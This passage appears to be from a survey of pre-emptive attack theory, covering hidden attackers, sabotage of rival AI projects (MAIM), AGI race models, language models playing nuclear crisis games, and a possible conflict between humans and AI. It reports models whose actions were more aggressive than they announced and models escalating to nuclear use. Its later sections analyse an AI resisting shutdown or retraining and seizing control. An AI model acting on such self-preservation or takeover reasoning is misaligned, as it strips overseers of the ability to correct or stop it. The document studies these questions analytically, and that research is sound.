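Collaboration can offer a benefit that hidden attackers can't replace. Suppose the neighbour returns collaboration, and this makes the finder certain to survive any step in which nobody attacks it. If there are no hidden helpers, the threshold for collaborating instead of doing neither is 0.10 with two later steps, 0.59 with twenty and 0.85 with sixty. If there may be hidden helpers, the threshold with sixty later steps is only 0.459, because a hidden agent might provide the same benefit as the partner.

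Even hidden attackers that ignore what the finder does can change which option is better. In another of Dam's examples, the neighbour will attack once even if the finder does not strike, and will keep attacking if the finder does. The finder's strikes succeed one time in five, and the neighbour's attacks one time in two. Over six later steps, doing neither is worth 3.56 steps and striking 3.34. Striking does better at first because it may destroy the neighbour before the neighbour attacks, but worse later because it provokes more attacks. Now suppose a hidden agent also attacks the finder in every step from the second of these steps on, with a 50% chance of success each time. The finder is then unlikely to live long enough for the later steps to matter much, so striking becomes slightly better, at 2.65 steps against 2.62.

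If hidden agents neither help nor reply, the finder can therefore know that one course is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good over every shorter period too. The course must also be at least as good if a hidden agent destroys the neighbour at any point. Both requirements still apply if replies are possible but can't arrive within the period.

### When a strike turns a stronger attacker away

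Hidden agents might be less dangerous to a finder that strikes if the strike deterred them by showing that the finder was dangerous. Dam shows that they can also be less dangerous to a finder that strikes when they have nothing to fear from it.

In Dam's example, the neighbour is harmless and there are two hidden attackers. The strong one already knows where the finder is. It can attack only once, with a 99% chance of success if the target is still there, and it wants to do as much damage as it can. The weak one succeeds only 10% of the time and won't learn where the finder is unless a strike reveals it.

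If the finder does neither, the strong attacker's expected gain from attacking it is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, where destroying the finder counts as 1. This is more than the 0.85 it could gain by attacking someone else, so it attacks the finder. If the finder strikes the neighbour, the weak attacker notices and attacks the finder first. The chance that the finder will already be gone reduces the strong attacker's expected gain from attacking it to 0.80, so the strong attacker attacks someone else instead.

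On average, the finder is there at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, and 1.97 if it does neither. Dam calls this displacement and compares it to prey that are safer because their predators get in each other's way. Konrad's raiders behave similarly when they pass over a rich country that someone has already raided.

Displacement occurs only if the amount the strong attacker could gain elsewhere falls within a narrow range. At 0.75 it would attack the finder in either case, and at 0.95 it would leave the finder alone in either case. A more capable second attacker widens this range but is itself more dangerous to the finder. If its attacks succeeded half the time, the strong attacker would turn away whenever it could gain between about 0.45 and 0.89 elsewhere, but the finder could expect only about 3.6 steps. To plan on displacement, the finder would also have to know about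 both attackers, and by assumption it has observed neither. The example shows that a strike can protect the finder in this way, but gives no reason to expect that it will.

### Where hidden agents appear in other models

Dam sorts models of this decision into those with no hidden agents, those in which hidden agents act but not in response to the deciding agent, and those in which they can respond to what it does. Contact between civilizations belongs in the last group because no civilization can rule out an unseen observer that will respond.

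Of the sixteen works that Dam examined, ten have no hidden agents. They include Kuusela and Roy's simulation, Powell's theory of preventive war, and the models of Che and colleagues and of Baliga and colleagues, where third parties matter but everyone knows who they are. Korhonen, Yu, and Jebari and Asker make verbal arguments about hidden civilizations, and the other three works use games or simulations. *Dark Forest Theory* has no third party in its main theorem, but the civilizations in its simulations can learn of a strike and respond.

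Nine of the sixteen works are the ones Dam found on strikes between civilizations, and the other seven are on conflict and seemed closest to the subject. Dam did not select the sixteen by any rule, so the count can't show how common hidden agents are in research on conflict as a whole.

Leaving out undetected rivals isn't always a mistake. Dam accepts the theorems of these ten works for situations in which the agent making the decision has observed everyone who could act in time. Israel's air strike in June 1967, for example, took a few hours, and its planners knew which countries had aircraft within range.

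## Attacks on rival AI projects

Governments racing to build advanced AI mostly know who their rivals are, but not how much progress those rivals have made. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work that people do, or superintelligence, which would far surpass people at nearly all of it.

Writers disagree about which of the basic games this is. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side keeps racing because the other might cheat, but thinks chicken fits better because a crash could mean extinction. Which game applies depends on what each government believes. A government will race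 whatever its rival does if it thinks coming second would be ruinous and a disaster is unlikely, but if it fears a disaster more than a tie, it would rather both sides held back, as in a stag hunt.

Companies can also race to deploy a system first, but a company can't bomb a competitor's data centre, so attacks are mainly an issue between states.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to give its owner control over everyone else. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state might begin by covertly interfering with a rival's training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and threats against other targets. If every state expects this response, all should be deterred from trying for dominance.

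The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has done anything to it, because the rival is about to become much stronger. MAIM is therefore a threat of preventive attack, and it follows Powell's reasoning about large, sudden shifts in power. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to the American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

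Nuclear deterrence is most stable when weapons can survive an attack, but MAIM depends on AI projects being vulnerable to one. These requirements are compatible as long as destroying a data centre leaves the victim's nuclear forces intact, because the victim then has no need to fire them early. They would conflict if the AI in the data centre could find submarines or stop missiles, because a government that expected to lose such a system might want to use it at once.

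The case for sabotage starts from the belief that a lead in AI could become permanent dominance through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Wildeford and Delaney, who are from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, but do not speak for it, doubt that any country would get far enough ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, they put China only about six months behind the United States and think it could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap.

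Even a state with an enormous lead in AI might not be able to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI won't make a disarming first strike reliable. He says nobody could test such a complex attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Lawfare also notes that rivals have usually copied new weapons quickly, and predicts that AI will spread even faster.

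But Karl Mueller, who also wrote for the collection, warns that leaders might launch a preventive attack if they feared that a rival was close to a disarming strike, even if such a strike was impossible.

### Whether rivals can see a dangerous project

To sabotage a dangerous project in time, a state has to recognize it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, data centres and computing power are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built for much less money than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. A state could also see a threat where there is none, since a country that stockpiles chips may only be preparing a national cloud service.

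Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has begun a recursion. It then sees warning signs, such as a jump in a data centre's power use, that would appear in 80% of cases with a recursion and 20% of cases without one. The chance rises to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. If sabotage is sure to work, it is worthwhile when this chance is higher than the attacker's loss from the sabotage divided by its loss from the rival's dominance. At 17%, a cyberattack with a ratio of 5% would be worthwhile, but a missile strike with a ratio of 50% would not.

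This is an argument for MAIM's gradual escalation, since a state can take the milder steps on weaker evidence. It also means five in six of those cyberattacks would hit a rival that had not begun a recursion. The victims might retaliate, and Arnold fears that each side would then attack early because it expected the other to do so.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that nobody has defined a usable red line, a limit that triggers an attack if a rival crosses it. Waiting for a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, might be too late. AI systems already help with AI research, and their share of the work could grow so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make a model more capable after its main training has finished. Foreign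 spies would find all this even harder to judge.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. But a state attacking the grid would know it was making an attack, while a state expanding its AI research may not know that its rival sees this as a bid for dominance.

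Under the proposal, a state that can't see a rival's AI project clearly would threaten to sabotage it unless the rival admits inspectors. MIRI's essay objects that this is circular, because the state can't tell when to carry out the threat until the inspectors are in. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but that would be a much more dangerous form of coercion.

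### Whether sabotage would work

Large AI projects are easy targets in some ways. Hendrycks and Khoja note that these projects need data centres too big and too hot to bury easily, that a powerful state could block their supply chains for months, and that their laboratories have weak security. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports estimates that one site in Indiana, built by Amazon for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts.

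On 1 March 2026, during a war, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. The attacks show that a state was willing to target data centres in wartime, but they don't show that a state could stop a large AI project spread over many sites.

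*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), is an early critique of MAIM. Mazarr later says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

Sabotage may also do only limited or temporary damage. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one saved before an attack. MIRI's essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, but neither stopped the other's progress.

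Cutting off the electricity might not work quickly either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how American authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped control. It describes two recent cases in which backup power kept data centres running after their grid connection was cut. A foreign attacker would face the same difficulty.

Whether a delay is enough depends on the attacker's aim. A delay only postpones the problem for an attacker that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether. But if the attacker wants to stop its rival from getting far ahead, a six-month delay could cancel out a six-month lead. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article counted stealing a model as a form of maiming, because theft also closes the gap.

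Developers can also protect themselves better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend only on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable.

### Whether the threat would restrain anyone

Rehman and colleagues ask why the threat of sabotage should stop a state from pursuing a project, since a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses it anyway. If a project costs 10, dominance is worth 100 and sabotage works 80% of the time, racing is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, while giving up is worth nothing. With the same cost and prize, the state races unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time.

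The state in this example would give up if successful sabotage also did 20 of damage to other things, because racing would then be worth 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6. According to MIRI's essay, MAIM will probably drift towards this kind of punishment, which is more likely to start a war. The state would also give up if doing so led to a joint slowdown worth 15 to each side, which it would prefer to racing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will push states into an agreement of this sort. They add that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because protecting its project would slow that state down.

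The saboteur can be deterred too. Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr sees another weakness in the threat of sabotage. A state might reach superintelligence before anyone attacked and then be able to prevent the attack.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put rough probabilities on the steps in the argument, taking the United States as the leader:

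| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities give about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as described. The figures are one person's judgement, but the theory requires every step to hold, so even at 80% for each step the chance would be only 51%.

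The most dangerous outcome is that the second step succeeds and the third fails, because China would then have attacked and the United States would be escalating. On Delaney's figures, the probability of this is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%.

In 2026 RAND researchers proposed protecting AI projects instead of leaving them exposed to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and defend their data centres in case either side breaks the promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment would justify a war. If AI instead reached superintelligence by rapidly improving itself,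 well-protected projects would be harder to stop.

Other American proposals come closer to recommending an attack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, on what the United States should do if China reaches AGI first. Stokes suggests sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, with bombs and missiles as the last and most dangerous resort. This is one analyst's proposal, not American policy. Mazarr's impression is that neither government has yet begun to consider the possibility of a sudden strategic defeat.

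### Getting there first instead of attacking

A state that fears its rival's AI can also try to deploy its own sooner. The finance scholar David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this pre-emption, although nobody attacks anyone. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and its current draft dates from May 2026. (Kwan Hong Tan, who simulated the dark forest, is a different author.) In the model, two players can each deploy an AGI that may turn out to be uncontrollable. If it does, both suffer the same catastrophe. The payoffs depend on:

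- π, the chance that the AGI is safe
- V, the value of a safe AGI
- S, the share of that value that goes to the player who comes second
- D, the loss to each player from a catastrophe
- I, the cost of deploying

The two positions are worth:

- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I / [(1 − 2S)π], whatever the size of D.

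Suppose π is 0.8, V is 100, I is 10 and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. The last column shows what happens if both players wait.

| Loss from a catastrophe (D) | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −330 | −400 | 0 |

In both rows, deploying first is better than coming second by 70, although each player expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the suicide region. With D at 1,000, a player who thought only about coming second would deploy at any V above 12.5, while a player with no rival would deploy only above 262.5. Increasing D raises only the second threshold, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

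In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, waiting is worth zero because each side can retaliate, so neither is attacked. If π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, the same numbers give a threshold of 262.5 for attacking, and doubling D raises it to 512.5. A more destructive war makes a nuclear power more cautious because waiting lets it avoid the war, whereas waiting in the AGI race doesn't protect a player from a rival's mistake.

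That conclusion depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival deploys with probability ρ when a player waits, waiting is worth −200ρ in the first row. Deploying is worth −130 if the player gets there first, so it is better than waiting only if ρ is above 65%. In the second row, ρ has to be above 82.5%. So the size of the catastrophe matters again once there is a reasonable chance that the rival will hold back.

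The race then looks like a stag hunt in which mutual restraint is best. Restraint would also give both players time for safety research, which in Tan's model makes AGI safer. If π rose to 0.95, deploying would be worth 35 (95 − 50 − 10) instead of −130.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that cooperation could be stable if the danger was greater than the advantage of being first. Tan acknowledges this finding but replies that the study's players choose before the race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side expects the other to keep going. Whether a large shared danger can stop a race therefore depends on whether each side believes the other is willing to stop.

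A player who thinks its own AGI would be safer has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its rival's AGI has a 70% chance of being safe, letting the rival go first is worth −300 in the first row and −600 in the second. The advantage of deploying first grows from 70 to 170 or 270. Fear of a catastrophe now speeds up the race, and if both players think their own AGI would be safer, at least one of them is wrong.

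Tan suggests sharing the prize or making reckless deployment expensive. With D at 1,000, the runner-up would need to receive about 49% of the prize to bring the race into line with what is best for both players jointly. A deposit of 2,000, forfeited by anyone who deployed without an independent safety certificate, would have the same effect, but Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe. Both schemes would need someone to enforce them after one side had won.

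### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Better information reduces mistaken attacks in the hidden-arming game, but it can make a race less safe, as Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In a simple version of their model, each of two teams has a random skill level and chooses a safety level, both between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level. The faster team builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI is safe. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 otherwise.

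If neither team knows any skill level, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that raised its level from 0.5 to 0.51 would make winning worth 2% more but cut its chance of winning from 50% to 49%, which cancels the gain.

If both skill levels are public, the leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. For example, if it is ahead by 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.3, the other team can win with a safety level just under 0.2. The leader has to keep cutting its safety level until the other team has no safety left to give up, which happens when the leader is at 0.1.

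| Leader's advantage in skill | Chance of disaster if nobody knows | Chance of disaster if everybody knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 20% |
| Average over all possible leads | 50% | 67% |

Teams become reckless when they learn that the race is close, while a leader who learns that it is far ahead can be careful. Information raises the average risk here because most races are close, with two random skill levels less than 0.5 apart three quarters of the time.

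Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied the same trade-off under broader assumptions. They found realistic cases in which revealing capabilities lowers the risk, because the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighs the danger of discovering a small one. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to decide the winner.

Tan expects monitoring to have both effects at different times. As long as inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from AGI, a player can safely take its time. Once they report that the rival is close to AGI, the player that is behind may rush out an unsafe system. In the earlier example, monitoring first pushes ρ below 65% and later above it.

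The essays by Kreps and colleagues contain a related dispute. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself makes developers cut corners. Judging by the models, the effect of openness depends on what it reveals. Proof that a rival has not started a recursion removes a reason to attack it, but from a detailed ranking of who is ahead, each side could also learn how much safety it must give up to win.

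### What rivals can observe now

Data centres are the part of a rival AI project that outsiders can see most easily. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories have estimated the power, water and floor space of eleven leading AI data centres in the United States and China. These figures can be used to estimate the most computing a site could do, but not what the computing is for, because the same processors can serve customers, train a new model or run thousands of AI researchers.

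Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they have released. A foreign government that judged the companies by their products would underestimate them, while one that knew about the unreleased models might think they were more dangerous than they are.

Outside auditors see more, but they don't work for the rival. Reuters reported on 3 December that six American companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. An audit for the American government may not reassure China, which would have to trust both the auditor and the government. Publishing the full results could help China catch up.

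Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is especially hard to inspect because its military and civilian uses depend on largely the same technology. An inspector who could check one would also learn secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies would have reason to join if governments paid more for approved systems and shut unapproved ones out of their markets. The arrangement might show which systems belong to an army, but a recursion could take place entirely inside a civilian company.

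Hendrycks and Khoja favour devices that report the location of AI chips, and data-centre inspections carried out partly by AI. An AI inspector could in principle answer one agreed question and keep everything else secret, which would ease the usual problem that inspections help an attacker. Both sides would first have to trust the inspector, and Arnold objects that such tools may not be ready in time.

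An older negotiation suggests that rivals could limit the activities they can already observe. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares AI with arms control, starting with early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviets offered three, and they never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests.

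For AI, the closest equivalent would be a limit on chip production or on the amount of computing power in one place. MIRI's essay argues for such early limits because governments could monitor them long before a recursion began, though it acknowledges that they would delay some of AI's benefits. Governments would also need to tighten the limits regularly, because developers can find ways to build a strong model with less computing power, as DeepSeek showed. A limit that rules out a dangerous project one year may allow it the next.

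## AI systems as the players

In an AI race between states, governments decide whether to attack, and the AI projects are the targets. AI systems could also make such decisions, as advisers to a government or in pursuit of their own goals. To study how AI systems choose, researchers have started having large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, play national leaders in a crisis. Unlike SHADOW, which had to learn its tactics by trial and error, these models have already learned from a great deal of human writing about strategy.

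### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. The two fictional states in the games loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and many more nuclear warheads, and the other has a much larger army.

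A turn works as follows:

1. Each model assesses the situation, the opponent's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces an intention and privately chooses an action, which may be different.
4. Both actions take effect at once. The side with the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the difference.
5. If an action is at the nuclear level, there is a 5% to 15% chance that an accident makes it more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knows it was one.

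The models choose from 30 actions, described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A side wins outright if it gets far enough ahead in territory. Nine games had no deadline in the story and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
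|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Action matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Action was more aggressive than announced | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Deliberately chose all-out nuclear war | Never | Never | Once |

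At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but only because accidents escalated its less extreme choices. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

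When little was at stake, 84% of Claude's actions matched its announcements. Once a crisis became nuclear, in 60% to 70% of cases it did more than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it.

GPT-5.2 changed its behavior more than the other models did when a game had a deadline. Without one, it mostly held back and lost. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had expected a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats. A record of restraint is good evidence about an opponent's next move only if the opponent's situation stays the same, but GPT-5.2 was now behind in a game that was about to end.

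Opponents usually did not back down after a threat. The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The opponent became less aggressive on the next turn after 27% of these threats, and after 25% of actions at the nuclear level. Payne concludes that deterrence mostly failed, though these rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents became less aggressive without being threatened.

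### How much the instructions explain

The rules reward escalation, because the more aggressive side gains territory and territory decides the winner. Nuclear war reduces both sides' forces but carries no other penalty for the winner. A model playing to win would therefore have little reason to make concessions, and if it makes none, that doesn't show it would make none in a crisis where war would do real harm.

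The stories push in the same direction. In the one about fear of a first strike, each leader reads in the prompt that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", that the enemy is making its final preparations, and that hesitation means annihilation. In the strike game, this amounts to setting both r and q close to one, where striking is the better choice. In one such game, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn, as the prompt had recommended. In another, Claude noted that its intelligence was only moderately reliable, opened by pulling its forces back, and eventually won.

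Payne's evidence for the effect of deadlines is suggestive but limited. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would come in games with deadlines. But those games also had different stories, including one in which defeat meant the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

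Payne also argues that conflict can speed up when both sides find each other credible. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and ended their game by the seventh. However, two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other credible too, and their game lasted the full 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon. The two games also had different scenarios, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of credibility.

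The evidence of deception depends on when models see each other's announcements, which Payne describes inconsistently. In one passage, a model has to decide whether to trust its opponent's announcement before seeing what the opponent does. In another, it sees the announcement only after both have acted. If the second description is right, a false announcement could build or damage a reputation, but it couldn't mislead the opponent about that turn's move.

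Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on people's ratings of its answers, which would tend to reward caution. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The models' willingness to use smaller nuclear weapons might come from Cold War writing that treated these weapons as usable, or from a lack of the fear that restrains human leaders. A model also has nothing to lose in a war game, but neither does a human player.

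### Earlier tests and written-in attacks

Concern about language models in crises predates these systems. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the experts, very sensitive to the scenario's wording, and unable to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

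Newer models do much better at the last of these. In Payne's games they described their opponents' habits fairly accurately, and about two thirds of Claude's forecasts were close to what the opponent did. They could still escalate readily and still responded strongly to the wording of a scenario. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the results are evidence of what such systems can do, not of how the current ones behave.

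Some differences between companies' models have appeared in more than one kind of game. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros published a study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this ruined them, and Claude was more flexible. Payne sees close parallels with the nuclear games, although those games used a later generation of models. The rules and scenario alone can't explain the differences, because they were the same for all the models.

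CosmoAgent, the system behind *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*, shows how easily a simulation can produce the attacks its designers built in. Language models run civilizations that can cooperate, hide or launch wars of annihilation. Each civilization has one of three worldviews, including "militarism", defined as treating pre-emptive aggression as essential for survival, and "isolationism", which means hiding from possible enemies. A second agent rejects any decision that doesn't fit the civilization's worldview.

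An attack by a militarist civilization therefore shows that the model followed its instructions, and is no evidence that attacking is rational or that a civilization would reach that conclusion on its own. The agents can change their worldview, but only to another of the three. The paper's illustration also names civilizations after the Trisolarans of Liu's novels, the Zerg of the *StarCraft* games and the Borg of *Star Trek*. A model that saw those names would have been trained on stories about how they behave.

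### Why humans and an AI might fight

A model that plays a president has no stake in the country's survival, but a future AI with its own goals might have one in a conflict with humans, because they could switch it off or change its goals. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining theory of war to AI with broadly human abilities. *The AI Safety Book*, a textbook, extends the same theory to conflict between AI agents.

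Goldstein argues that both of the theory's main causes of war would be especially likely between humans and AI. The first is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. An AI's abilities are hard to measure, its inner workings are hard to interpret, and it may draw different conclusions than humans would from the same evidence. Fearon's argument that rational parties with the same information should agree would then give little reason to expect agreement.

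Second, humans and AI systems may be unable to make binding promises to each other while power is shifting. Suppose an AI's chance of winning a conflict would rise from 5% now to 95% later. By Powell's condition for very patient parties, humans should act first unless the conflict would destroy more than about 47% of what is at stake. Switching off a weak system would normally destroy far less than that. The AI may instead be the side losing power, if its owner plans to retrain it or replace it with a newer model.

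The conflict could also be a stag hunt. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI either stays peaceful or tries to seize control. If the AI would gain by seizing control even from humans who trusted it, conflict is the only equilibrium. If it would lose, there is also a peaceful equilibrium, but fear can still push both sides into conflict. Making an AI peaceful is therefore not enough to prevent conflict if humans can't tell that the AI is peaceful.

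### Giving AI systems something to lose

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein think the law could make peace more attractive. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) considers an AI about as capable as humans whose goals partly conflict with theirs. It leaves out systems too weak to resist and those so strong that they would have nothing to fear.

Today an AI is its developer's property. The developer has reason to delete or retrain one that pursues the wrong goals, and the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs, where a human "attack" includes shutting the AI down:

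| | Other attacks | Other leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Leave it alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would do little to deter it, because it already expects the worst possible outcome if humans achieve their goals.

A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans go on exploiting the AI but treat it better by giving it part of their 5,000. The AI will obey if it gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting back, and humans will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone if they keep more than 3,000. Giving the AI 1,500 meets both conditions, since humans keep 3,500. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would meet both. The AI might also doubt that humans would honour a right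 that made them give up so much, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, an AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing power. Courts can enforce such a small exchange, but not a promise never to attack humanity, because a successful attack might leave no courts. If each side gains 3 per exchange, its total gain passes 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges, so continued trade is worth more than a surprise attack.

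They also list rights that would make AI more dangerous. A right to self-improvement could cause the sudden shifts in power that lead to preventive attacks. A right to privacy would make an AI's strength harder to judge, and a right to copy itself could quickly leave humans outnumbered.

### Whether trade would keep the peace

Trade doesn't remove the danger of a first strike. A side that expects the other to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. The proposal turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the other side is equally likely to attack or trade, attacking is worth 3,000 on average and trading is worth half of all future trade. Trade is therefore risk-dominant only if it will eventually bring each side more than 6,000, which takes 2,000 exchanges instead of 1,667.

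Each side also has to value the next exchange almost as much as the current one. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if an exchange in the next round is worth δ times as much as one now, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is any lower, no number of exchanges is enough. With one exchange a day, each side could discount the future by up to about 20% a year, and with one a month, by up to about 0.7%.

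A risk that trade will end has the same effect as discounting. If each exchange had a 1% chance of being the last, all future trade would be worth only 300. An AI that expected its owner to replace it soon would have little reason to protect a long trading relationship. Larger gains from each exchange would make peace easier to sustain, but nobody knows how large those gains would be.

Humans would also need to still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AI became better at every task. An AI with a limited number of chips could do better by using them for its most valuable work and paying people to maintain its servers. But they concede that their proposal would fail if the AI were short of energy, which people also need, and could do better by taking it and letting humans starve.

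They cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomized trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, neither side in that conflict expected the other's labour to become worthless.

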